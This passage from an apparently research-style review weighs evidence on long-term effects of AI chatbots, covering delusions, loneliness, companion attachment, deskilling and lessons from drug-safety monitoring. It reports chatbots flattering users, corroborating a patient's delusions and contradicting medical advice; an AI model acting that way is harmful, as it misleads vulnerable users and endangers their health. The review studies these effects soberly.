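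Delusions are a slow harm, but people noticed them without a long-term study. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, 64 of the 185 accounts gave a length of use, and the median was 12 months. People described relatives' "spiritual delusions" on Reddit, and magazines then reported on them. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) report in *Technological folie à deux* that two of them had seen similar patients in British clinics. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, described a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, and noted that most earlier accounts had come from the news media.

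Individual cases were enough to reveal this harm because it is distinctive. Raters found clear delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts, and in 47 of those the person believed that an AI was conscious. Unlike depression, a delusion like that is itself evidence that the product was involved. There is often a transcript as well, and Shah and Morrin could quote from their patient's conversations.

A test before release might also have given some warning. Dohnány and colleagues had one copy of an OpenAI model play a user with some degree of paranoia and another play the chatbot, in 300 conversations of ten turns each. The simulated user and the chatbot each became more paranoid as the other did. So the model, at least, could be drawn into a user's suspicions.

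The cases can't show how often chatbots cause delusions, or whether they cause them at all in people who would otherwise have stayed well. Shah and Morrin's patient had drug-induced mania. In the 185 accounts, most of the dated harms began between April and September 2025, just after OpenAI's over-eager update and its extension of ChatGPT's memory, but more people were using chatbots by then too. The reports also differ depending on who writes them. The share mentioning isolation was 54 percentage points higher among families and friends than among the affected people, and the share mentioning loss of insight was 38 points higher. Part of that gap may be because relatives write about more severe cases. Still, a reporting system open only to users would probably miss many of the worst-affected people, since people with delusions don't usually recognize them as delusions. Tracking would be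 useful here for counting cases after the first reports.

### Effects that come late or change direction

Parikh and colleagues sketch a study of chatbots and depression in teenagers. Researchers would recruit 13- to 17-year-olds who have never been diagnosed with depression, record their chatbot use for twelve months through questionnaires and app logs, and count new depressive episodes, identified by diagnosis or by a score of at least 11 on a standard questionnaire. They would adjust for earlier mental health, family income, social media use and friendships. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge three problems: teenagers prone to depression may seek out chatbots, chatbot use displaces other activities, and the chatbot changes during the year.

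Twelve months is still a small part of a childhood. If a child starts using an AI tutor at eight and the effect on her reading or confidence shows at sixteen, the company that made the tutor would struggle to find it. She will probably have used several other products by then, and the company may have closed. Long-running cohort studies follow thousands of children whatever products they use, so researchers could add questions about AI to each round. To find effects on careers, they could use tax and employment records, which also outlast any one product. But these sources are slow, and a whole school generation would have used the product by the time they showed a harm.

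An early benefit that later reverses is easier to study but also easier to misjudge, because a short test would show only the benefit. For instance, the research on AI companions and loneliness that Li and colleagues cite covered only a week of use. The company's own figures may also mislead, because they can leave out people who have stopped using the product. Suppose 1,000 lonely people start using a companion and all of them feel better at first. Six months later it still helps 400 and no longer helps 600, of whom 500 have left. A survey of the remaining 500 users would find that it helps 80 per cent of them, although it still helps only 40 per cent of those who started.

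The remedy is to follow everyone who started, including those who quit, alongside a comparison group. Academics can do this as well as companies can, if they have the funding to continue. The trials that Mitchell and colleagues describe lasted three to twelve weeks, so a benefit that reversed after six months would have looked like a benefit in all of them.

### Harms to a whole group

To get repeatable results from a random number generator, a programmer sets a starting value, called a seed. Almost any number will do, but many programmers have long chosen 42, a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined 61,565 public entries to programming contests from 2019 to mid-2026. Among entries that set a seed, the share using 42 was already rising before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The share was about 42 per cent at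 the release and 91.9 per cent by May 2026.

Choosing 42 harms no programmer, and no user would think to report it. The sameness shows up only when the choices of thousands of people are compared. It could still matter if the shared default were faulty code instead of a harmless number, because the same fault would appear in many programs at once, including software used by people who have never used an AI. Burtch, who needed no company data for this work, also found that the code had become more alike in its wording but not in how it approached the problem. He warns that earlier findings of AI making texts more alike may not mean that ideas are converging.

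Another possible group harm is that people stop asking each other for help. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked 248 office workers to imagine doing various tasks with or without AI and to rate how likely they would be to turn to a colleague. Ratings were 0.24 points lower with AI on a five-point scale. The drop was largest for brainstorming, at 0.41 points, and too small to distinguish from chance for looking up facts and seeking reassurance about their work. A colleague who is no longer asked for help also loses something, even if they don't use AI themselves. But the study measured intentions in imagined situations, and actual behaviour may differ.

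Data on actual behaviour have so far been more reassuring, at least online. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) counted posts in 26 Reddit communities where people ask practical questions, such as legal or technical ones, and in 90 hobby communities where a chatbot is a poor substitute. It compared the six months after ChatGPT's release with the same months a year earlier. Relative to the hobby groups, posts in the advice groups rose by an estimated 5.1 per cent, and the data ruled out a fall of more than 3.4 per cent. Earlier studies of Reddit and of Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, had reported falls of 8 to 25 per cent.

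To see why the answers differed, Ibrahim and Zaki repeated their analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. They found "effects" as large as the published ones, because different kinds of community had already been growing and shrinking at different rates. For instance, posts in groups devoted to idle curiosity fell by 18 per cent after the launch, but they had already been falling by about 18 per cent a year. National statistics would need the same check, since a trend that began before a product arrived can easily be mistaken for the product's effect. The Reddit result is also limited because its main comparison ends in May 2023, when far fewer people used chatbots than do now.

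One company would struggle to track harms like these. It could measure how similar its chatbot's answers are, but not whether people in an office talk to each other less. Withholding the product from randomly chosen people would help little, because they would still work in the same offices as everyone else. Parikh and colleagues borrow a distinction from research on air pollution between personal exposure, which comes from using AI oneself, and ambient exposure, which comes from living among people and institutions that use it. Someone who has never opened a chatbot may still have an insurance claim decided by AI. A company's user survey would not reach that person, but a national health or labour survey could.

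National statistics have the opposite weakness, because they make it hard to isolate the effect of a single product. In a country of 250 million adults, the 500,000 extra cases of depression would raise the national rate from 5.0 to 5.2 per cent, and a recession could easily cause the same rise. To separate the two, statisticians would need to know who was using which product, and when the product changed. Parikh and colleagues point out that when a platform alters its safety filters, the sudden change in exposure gives researchers something to compare. Companies could make such comparisons possible, even for harms they can't measure themselves, by publishing a dated log of product changes and the number of users by age and region.

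## What have the longest studies of AI users found?

At least two studies have followed chatbot users for about a year, but neither had a comparison group that went without the product. The large randomised trials compare groups but last four weeks or less.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the first large trials, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of topic (open-ended, personal or non-personal).

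Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. It is unclear whether ChatGPT caused either change, because all nine groups used it. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could have produced both.

The comparisons between groups are more informative. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, people who spoke to it ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than people who typed. That advantage shrank as daily use rose. Heavier users were also lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, but the researchers had not assigned anyone to heavy use. Their analysis adjusts for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't account for later events, such as a breakup in the second week that could make someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT every night.

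Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes of use a day, barely more than the researchers required, and even the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes.

OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes the trial as pre-registered. Fang and colleagues label their many findings about personality and attitudes as exploratory. They tested a long list of traits against four outcomes, so some of those findings are probably flukes.

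According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), OpenAI also followed around 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months, about three times as long as the trial. It tracked changes in their use but not in their loneliness. OpenAI found that emotional use was concentrated in a small group and warned that averages across the platform might not reveal the effects of that use.

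A second four-week trial varied the chatbot's personality. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) identified a direction in the internal activity of Llama 3.1, an openly available model, that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. Adding to the activity in that direction makes the model warm and inclined to talk about itself, while subtracting makes it cold and formal. The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to five settings along this range and asked them to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday. In a companion trial, another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again a month later.

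At first, people rated the warm models 11 points higher than the cold ones for engagement, on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, a reduction of 62 per cent. Slightly more than half of this reduction came from people getting to like the cold models, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per session, and the rest from a fall of 0.17 points per session in the warm models' ratings.

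Attachment, by contrast, increased over the month. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. Their sadness was about 6 points higher with the warm models, and it rose with both kinds of model, but faster with the warm ones. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so some of it may be a reaction to the end of the study.

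Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the AI more while liking it less, and 23 per cent fitted that description. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, one more person will fit it. The evidence for this estimate is modest (p = 0.025, one-sided), and the description is based only on people's ratings, so fitting it doesn't amount to a diagnosis of dependence.

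The trial found no effect of warmth on well-being, and it was large enough to make that result informative. Emotional health differed by 0.00 SD between warm and cold models, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.05 to 0.05. That would count as equivalent under the 0.05 SD margin in the invented registration for ChatGPT's memory. Social health, which mostly reflects loneliness and contact with other people, was 0.04 SD better with the warm models, but the interval ran from −0.02 to 0.10, so the result would be unclear under the same rule. Everyone in the trial used some version of the AI, so neither figure compares users with non-users.

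The topic of conversation had a small effect. People who spent the month discussing their emotions ended with emotional health 0.06 SD lower than people who spent it discussing politics. Discussing politics may have helped, rather than discussing emotions doing harm, because only the politics group ended up better off than people who had a single session. But the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so the comparison with single-session users is weaker than the others.

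Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 1,820 reached the final session, and dropout did not differ noticeably between versions of the model. The researchers pre-registered both trials and note in the paper where they departed from the plan.

A chatbot's flattery may affect users more than its warmth does. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five pre-registered studies with 3,075 people in total. At the end of the one study that lasted three weeks, people who used a sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real social lives, and almost as likely to take a personal problem to the AI as to close friends and family.

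This result is in some tension with the other trial's, because warmth and flattery are related. When Kirk and colleagues made their model warmer, its sycophancy scores rose steeply. But the two teams measured different things. People can grow less satisfied with their friends for some time before they see less of them or feel lonelier. If that happened here, three or four weeks would be long enough to detect the drop in satisfaction but not the later changes. Only a longer trial could show whether lower satisfaction leads to less contact or more loneliness.

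### Does memory make a difference?

Two trials have tested something close to the memory feature in the invented registration. Half of Kirk's participants talked to a model that received summaries of their earlier conversations. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember them, they gave it 83.6 points out of 100, compared with 33.0 from the other half. After four weeks, memory had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health, but it had made the AI seem slightly more like a friend (by 3 points) and slightly more conscious (by 4.5 points).

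Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, ran a shorter trial at Google DeepMind. For five days in a row, participants spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking a chatbot for advice about their relationships. One group used a chatbot with memory of the previous days, another used one with a profile of them drawn from a questionnaire, and a third used one with no information about them. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session, and memory did not add to the closeness.

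The trial did find that the number of personal details in users' messages grew faster in the memory group than in the group whose chatbot remembered nothing. Yet people in the memory group did not report opening up any more than the others did. A company that relied on questionnaires would have concluded, apparently wrongly, that memory does not make users reveal more.

On the first day, people with the memory version were less willing to take the chatbot's advice, although it had nothing to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the cause may have been the chatbot's instructions on how to personalise its replies. If the study had lasted only one day, memory itself could easily have seemed to be the cause.

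Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 completed all five, and dropout rates were similar across the three groups. The researchers had registered the study and report one departure from their plan: they compared people's comfort with asking different kinds of adviser using a single statistical model instead of a separate one for each kind. This seems harmless, since it lets them test the differences directly.

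The two trials used different tasks and measures, so it is encouraging that both found that memory has little effect. This fits the invented prediction that memory would raise loneliness by only 0.02 SD. But five days or four weeks of assigned conversations give a chatbot little information about a user to remember. The trials don't show what effect memory has after a user has talked to a chatbot about their marriage, job and health for three years.

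### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can also study a chatbot's effects by taking it away from people who already use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked for ChatGPT messages sent from other devices. Zhao told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that she wanted to study sustained use because many experiments had already looked at people starting to use AI (Dolan (2026), *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*).

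Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the group that took the long break. Its members also saw more people face to face and felt better supported, and they spent no less time working. In written answers, some described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues, although 42 per cent of the answers reported little or no change in their social lives. For 84 per cent of them, the most frequent use of ChatGPT was productivity rather than friendship.

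The result is important if it holds, because it suggests that a chatbot can make people lonelier by being useful. But there are several reasons to be cautious about it.

The researchers recruited enough people to detect a difference of 0.30 SD, but the effect they found was a third of that. A study of this size can still detect a smaller effect if it measures the same people several times, because adjusting for each person's earlier scores removes much of the noise. The reported p-value of 0.028 implies a standard error of about 0.045 SD, so an estimate has to reach about 0.09 SD to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, any significant result would exaggerate it by at least three-quarters.

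The result would be unclear under the rule in the invented registration. The 90 per cent interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.17 SD, so it excludes zero but includes effects smaller than the 0.05 margin.

The researchers also departed from their registered plan, which was to compare scores at the start and end, adjusting for each person's starting score. Their main analysis instead uses all five surveys and adjusts for demographic characteristics. They disclose this in a footnote and report that a version of the planned analysis, reweighted for people who dropped out, gave estimates of similar size and direction. That is reassuring about the size of the effect, but an analysis that uses fewer surveys usually estimates it less precisely.

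They had registered separate directional predictions for loneliness and emotional state, and the data supported only the one for loneliness. A strict correction for testing both would double the loneliness p-value to 0.056, just over the usual threshold of 0.05. Broader well-being did not change detectably either.

In the long-break group, 85.9 per cent of people finished, against 74.3 per cent in the short-break group, perhaps because the long break came with an $80 bonus and the short one with $5.71. Dropout from the short-break group could explain the whole effect only if the people who left had improved by about 0.39 SD more than those who stayed. That would be a large difference over two weeks, but a much smaller one would explain half of the effect.

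What troubles me-too surveys of this kind most is self-report.

People who give up chatbots for two weeks know they are doing so, and they may report the improvement they expect. Two weeks after the study ended, the long-break group reported using AI less than the other group, by 0.43 SD. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' actual use did not differ significantly. In the same follow-up survey, the groups differed in loneliness by 0.16 SD, more than during the break, and those answers may have the same bias.

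The break reduced loneliness more in people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, but its effect did not vary with how many minutes a day they used it. This is what one would expect if the harm builds up over the years. But people chose when to sign up, and early users differ from later ones in many other ways.

OpenAI helped pay the participants through a research grant, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows*. The researchers say they had already decided to study ChatGPT and that the company had no part in the design or analysis.

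### A year later

Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters, including friends, therapists and romantic partners. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 of its adult users in the United States and tried to survey them again about twelve months later, when only 439 (37 per cent) responded. Most of the loss was unrelated to chatbots, since 60 per cent of the original participants had left Prolific, the website where they had been recruited. A company studying its own users would not lose touch with them in this way.

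Heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return for the second survey, so comparing the raw averages is misleading. Life satisfaction averaged 4.99 on a seven-point scale in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the first figure includes everyone and the second includes only the returners, who were less happy to begin with. The researchers apply a standard correction for selective dropout, but it can't fully account for differences they did not measure.

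Their main finding is that people who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and that people who used them intensively at that point had lower well-being. These people also spent less time with others in person. The researchers say this mainly explains the link between later intensive use and lower well-being, but they estimate that it accounts for only about a quarter of that link. Early use had no significant direct link with later well-being. When the direct and indirect links are combined, well-being is about 0.06 standard deviations (SD) lower for each SD of early use.

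The second survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being all at once, so it's unclear which came first. Unhappiness may lead people to stay at home and talk to a chatbot, which would produce the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues tested how much the timing mattered by simulating people's chatbot use between the surveys. The closer the simulated use was to the first survey, the weaker its link with later well-being. This may be because recent use matters more, or because unhappiness comes first. The paper's methods section doesn't mention pre-registration, so readers can't tell which of these links the researchers expected.

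The other year-long study, *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found much better outcomes with a different product. It followed 299 American adults with at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety who used Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where some of the researchers work. Their depression scores were 0.93 SD below the starting level after ten weeks and 0.98 SD below it after twelve months. Their loneliness also decreased.

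These are very large changes, but the study had no control group. People tend to download a mental-health app when they feel particularly bad, and many would have felt better a few months later anyway. The study also included only people who completed at least one follow-up survey, which left out anyone who tried the app and quit right away.

The twelve-month figure is hard to interpret because only 35 per cent of participants used Ash at all in the second half of the year. Either the benefit lasted long after most people had stopped, as it can with psychotherapy, or much of the improvement was ordinary recovery. Hull and colleagues note that the improvement was larger than people in control groups usually show, which is some evidence that the app helped. But those groups came from other trials, which recruited and excluded people differently. A randomised waiting-list group would have been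 a much better comparison.

### What happens to skills when the AI is gone?

The studies of skill measure what people can do without help, so they depend less on what participants say about themselves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out polyps, which are growths in the bowel. It included only examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months afterwards.

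A fall of 6 percentage points in an experienced doctor's detection rate would matter a great deal to patients. But the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI. The centres were also busier in the second period, with 1,382 colonoscopies, including those done with AI, up from 795, and tired or hurried doctors may miss more. The result justifies running a trial, but it is not yet strong evidence of how much skill doctors lose.

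*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in mathematics with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version designed to give hints instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised scores on the practice problems by 48 per cent, but when its users then took an exam without it, they scored 17 per cent lower than the students who had used only books and notes. The hint-giving version raised practice scores by 127 per cent and did not detectably lower exam scores.

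The students with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, so a survey of satisfied users would not have revealed the harm. Measuring how well they did while using the product would not have revealed it either.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) found something similar among adults in an experiment described in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic paper. They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library and gave half of them an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those who asked the assistant for explanations tended to score higher on the quiz than those who let it write the code.

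These three experiments are short. Two are about people failing to learn a skill, and the colonoscopy study is about people losing a skill they already had. None shows whether the gap would widen with years of use or close after a few weeks of practice without AI.

### Do the short and long studies disagree?

The table puts the studies of well-being in order of length.

| Study | Length | People | What it compared | Main result |
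|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days | 999 of 1,107 finished | Memory, a profile, or neither | Closeness rose in all groups; memory added nothing |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks, then a survey 2 weeks later | 500 of 625 finished | 14 days or 1 day without AI | Loneliness 0.10 SD lower after the long break |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | 3,075 across five studies | Sycophantic AI and other styles | Less satisfaction with real social contact |
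| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | 981 in the final sample | Nine ways of using ChatGPT | Slightly less loneliness and less socialising, cause unclear |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | 1,820 of 1,996 finished | Warmer and colder models | More attachment, no change in well-being |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 12 months | 439 of 1,182 returned | Heavier and lighter users | Continued heavy use went with lower well-being |
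| Hull and colleagues | Up to 12 months | 299, of whom 106 used it after month six | No comparison group | Depression 0.98 SD lower |

The studies in the table and the earlier research, in which companions relieved loneliness within a week, differ in product, population and method as well as length. Together they do not support the conclusion that companions help for a week, do nothing over a month and do harm over a year. Even the two studies that lasted a year had opposite results. Ash's users had come for help with depression, while most of Character.AI's had not, and this difference could easily matter more than time.

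The clearest disagreement between short-term and long-term results comes from a single trial, in which Kirk and colleagues compared the same people's first and twentieth sessions. A company that tested its chatbot for one day would have concluded that users much prefer a warm model. After a month, the preference was less than half as strong. If it kept shrinking at the same rate, it would disappear at about the thirty-second session, and people would then prefer the cold model. It could just as well level off at 3 points. A company with a warm chatbot could register a prediction about which will happen and would know the answer within another month.

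Some effects appeared only after repeated use. After a month of conversations with a warm model, people were more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, but a single conversation had no such effect. Similarly, emotional conversations were associated with worse emotional health only in the month-long trial.

Loneliness fell when people used ChatGPT for four weeks, and also when they gave it up for two weeks. These results seem to conflict, but the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues didn't compare users with people who weren't using ChatGPT, so its result should carry much less weight. The trials also studied different changes, as Fang and colleagues asked people to add a few minutes of conversation to their day, whereas Zhao and colleagues removed a tool that people already relied on.

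### Could anyone have predicted the results?

Psychologists could have predicted the direction of the attachment result, because they have long distinguished between liking something and wanting it. Kirk and colleagues built their trial around that distinction. Psychologists would have found it harder to predict that people would grow to like the cold models almost exactly as fast as they tired of the warm ones.

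There were plausible arguments both ways about the effects of the break from ChatGPT. An assistant that saves people time could leave them more time for friends, or it could replace the friends they used to ask for help. The researchers predicted a direction in advance and were right about loneliness but not about people's emotional state.

Expert predictions would probably have been least accurate about memory. In both trials, personalisation mostly didn't have a strong effect on users' psychology and relationships, although Akbulut and colleagues observe that people often assume it does. If OpenAI had registered a prediction that memory would have a large effect on closeness or loneliness, this evidence would have counted against that prediction.

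The mathematics experiment shows that an obvious early measure can be a poor basis for predictions. A company that extrapolated from practice scores with the ordinary chatbot would have predicted better exam results, but the results were worse.

### Who has not been studied?

Every well-being study in the table that states an age limit or range covers adults. OpenAI excluded anyone who reported being under 18, as did the trials in Britain and the survey of Character.AI's users. The Turkish students were teenagers, but the experiment measured their mathematics performance for part of a school year, not their friendships or mental health. None of these studies follows children over several years, so they provide no direct evidence on whether a child who grows up with a chatbot will find it harder to make friends or concentrate.

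None of these studies follows the same users through several known generations of a model. Kirk and colleagues kept one model fixed, which made their results easier to interpret but the conditions less like ordinary use. Character.AI may have changed substantially during the year between Zhang and colleagues' surveys. They had no access to its internal records, so they could not tell whether it had changed or whether a change had affected anyone's well-being.

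The participants are also a narrow group. At least four of the studies recruited through Prolific, whose members complete online tasks for money. Of the other studies in the table, those with a clear location took place in the United States. The experiment on taking a break from ChatGPT included only people who accepted $40 a week to go without AI. This excluded anyone who felt unable to manage without it for that price, who might have had the most to gain or lose from a break.

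## How well does the tracking of drugs after approval work?

Drug approval trials have gaps much like those in studies of chatbots. Most enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to the medical news site MDedge. They also leave out many of the people who will later take the drug. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies* (2026) points out that most patients in ordinary treatment for depression would not have qualified for a typical antidepressant trial.

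To measure how much trials before approval miss, a 2017 study by Nicholas Downing, Joseph Ross and colleagues followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. It counted "safety events", meaning withdrawals from the market, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US label) and public safety communications. By February 2017, 71 of the drugs (32 per cent) had had at least one. Three of the 123 events were withdrawals, Fricker reports for the website ecancer. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. ChatGPT will have been available for that long in early 2027.

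These figures depend on how hard the FDA looked for problems as well as on how dangerous the drugs were, since a regulator that never looked would find no safety events. They also depend on what counts as a safety event. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2026) found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs had a later safety action, after a median of only 2.2 years. Some of the difference is probably because the FDA approved those drugs early, on preliminary evidence. But most of the actions were ordinary label warnings, which Downing and colleagues did not count.

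### Reports from doctors and patients

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Some of their babies had hands or feet attached almost directly to the trunk. Most obstetricians had never seen this rare condition, so even a few cases stood out. In late 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, and William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, separately identified thalidomide as the likely cause. Grünenthal withdrew it in West Germany within two weeks of Lenz's warning.

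By then the drug had injured around 10,000 children. The injury was extremely distinctive, yet it took four years to trace to the drug, partly because nobody was collecting the cases that individual doctors saw. The Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Denmark set up the first national reporting systems in the 1960s, and the World Health Organization started an international one, according to *Pharmacists' Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia*.

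The FDA now handles about 6 million reports a year on drugs, vaccines, devices, foods and other products. In March 2026 it began merging seven databases into one and publishing reports as they arrive instead of quarterly.

Most side effects are never reported to the official systems that track drugs after approval. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that looked for side effects intensively and then checked how many had reached the official system. In the median study, 94 per cent had not. Among studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85 per cent. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* (2026) still relies on a 2006 estimate and describes the true extent of under-reporting as unknown.

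Even a severe and obvious injury can go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, which is often a reaction to a drug, causes large areas of skin to die and peel away. Canada's monitoring programme received reports of only 4 per cent of 674 cases over six years, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

A low reporting rate may not matter much when an injury is rare and distinctive. If doctors had reported 6 per cent of 10,000 thalidomide injuries, a regulator would have had 600 reports of an otherwise very rare condition. Reports can also point to some slow harms. *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases* (2026) describes an analysis of cancers in people taking drugs for rheumatoid arthritis. With the older drugs, the cancers typically appeared between 3.6 and 7.1 years after treatment began. But the editorial warns that an unusual number of reports may reflect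 people's reporting habits as much as the drug's effects.

A report cannot show what would have happened without the drug, and experts are poor at guessing. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* (2026) gives an example from a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide. Investigators who did not know which patients had received the drug judged that it had caused five deaths, but three of those patients had been taking the placebo.

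Asking patients directly produces many more reports. In a trial that *Medication Monitoring in a Nurse-Led Respiratory Outpatient Clinic* cites, patients volunteered between 1.5 and 5.1 per cent of their drug-related problems to doctors, but reported 29 to 49 per cent when given a questionnaire about known side effects. An AI company could easily do the same, because it can show a questionnaire to any user. It would need to ask non-users the same questions, since a list of symptoms also prompts people to mention complaints unrelated to the product.

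Despite their faults, reports often lead to regulatory action. Meera Dhodapkar and colleagues examined 603 potential safety problems that the FDA had identified from reports between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021 the agency had resolved 68.5 per cent of them, and 78 per cent of those had led to regulatory action, according to HealthDay News (2022). For problems reported in 2014 and 2015, the researchers also looked for supporting evidence. Published studies supported only about a third of the resulting actions, and public assessments from the FDA's own search of health records supported none, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Either the FDA had evidence that it did not publish, or it acted on little evidence.

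### Studies that the regulator requires

Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx in 1999. Many people who took it for arthritis were at an age when heart attacks are common, so their doctors had little reason to suspect the drug when a patient had one.

Evidence that rofecoxib might cause heart attacks came in 2000 from a randomised trial of 8,076 patients. Heart attacks occurred in 0.4 per cent of the patients on rofecoxib and 0.1 per cent of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen had protected the heart. Because the trial had no placebo group, it could not show whether naproxen had lowered the risk or rofecoxib had raised it. The chatbot trials that compare warm models with cold ones have the same weakness.

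The answer came from another Merck trial, which was testing whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. Among its 2,586 patients, 46 on rofecoxib and 26 on a placebo had a heart attack, a stroke or another event caused by a blood clot. Adjusted for time in the trial, the rate was 1.92 times as high on rofecoxib as on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues later estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

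If rofecoxib raised the rate of these events to 1.92 times the usual rate, it would account for about 48 per cent of them among its users. A doctor who blamed it for one patient's heart attack would therefore have been wrong slightly more often than right. Reports alone were unlikely to settle the question, however many doctors sent, but a trial with only 72 events came close to settling it.

Before 2007, the FDA could require studies after approval only in a few situations, such as when it had approved a drug early or had postponed studies in children. A law passed that year allowed it to order a study of any serious risk, including one discovered after approval. But *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* found that the FDA neither required nor agreed on a new clinical study for 37 of the 110 new drugs it approved from 2009 to 2012.

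The studies that the FDA does require often run late. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* for fiscal 2024 counts 1,636 required studies that were still open at the end of September 2024. Of these, 30 per cent had fallen behind their original schedule.

| Reason for the study | Open | Behind schedule | Share behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious safety risk | 885 | 218 | 25% |
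| Use in children | 620 | 252 | 41% |
| Confirming a benefit after early approval | 113 | 19 | 17% |
| Drugs approved on animal evidence | 18 | 0 | 0% |
| All required studies | 1,636 | 489 | 30% |

The studies of children are the furthest behind, which is a bad sign for AI, where long studies of children are also missing.

The table could overstate or understate how often studies run late. Late studies stay on the list while finished ones leave it, so a count of open studies exaggerates the share that run late. But 616 of the 1,147 studies that were on schedule had not begun, because their planned start dates had not arrived.

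Following all the studies required in a single year is more informative. The FDA required 316 in fiscal 2018. By September 2024, companies had completed 112 of them (35 per cent) to the FDA's satisfaction and were late on another 75 (24 per cent). The FDA had released companies from 64 more (20 per cent), which it does when a study is no longer feasible or useful, or when the company has formally withdrawn the drug's application. The remaining 65 were on schedule or awaiting the FDA's review.

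Companies eventually finish most of the studies that they agree or are required to do after a drug is approved. The FDA's *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* follows 1,553 such studies that were outstanding in September 2007. By the end of 2024, companies had completed 72 per cent, the FDA had released them from 26 per cent, and 28 studies were still open. Such delays may be tolerable for a drug that doctors prescribe for decades. But OpenAI has replaced or extended ChatGPT's memory several times since 2024, so a study that took six years would describe a product that no longer existed.

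### One margin for every diabetes drug

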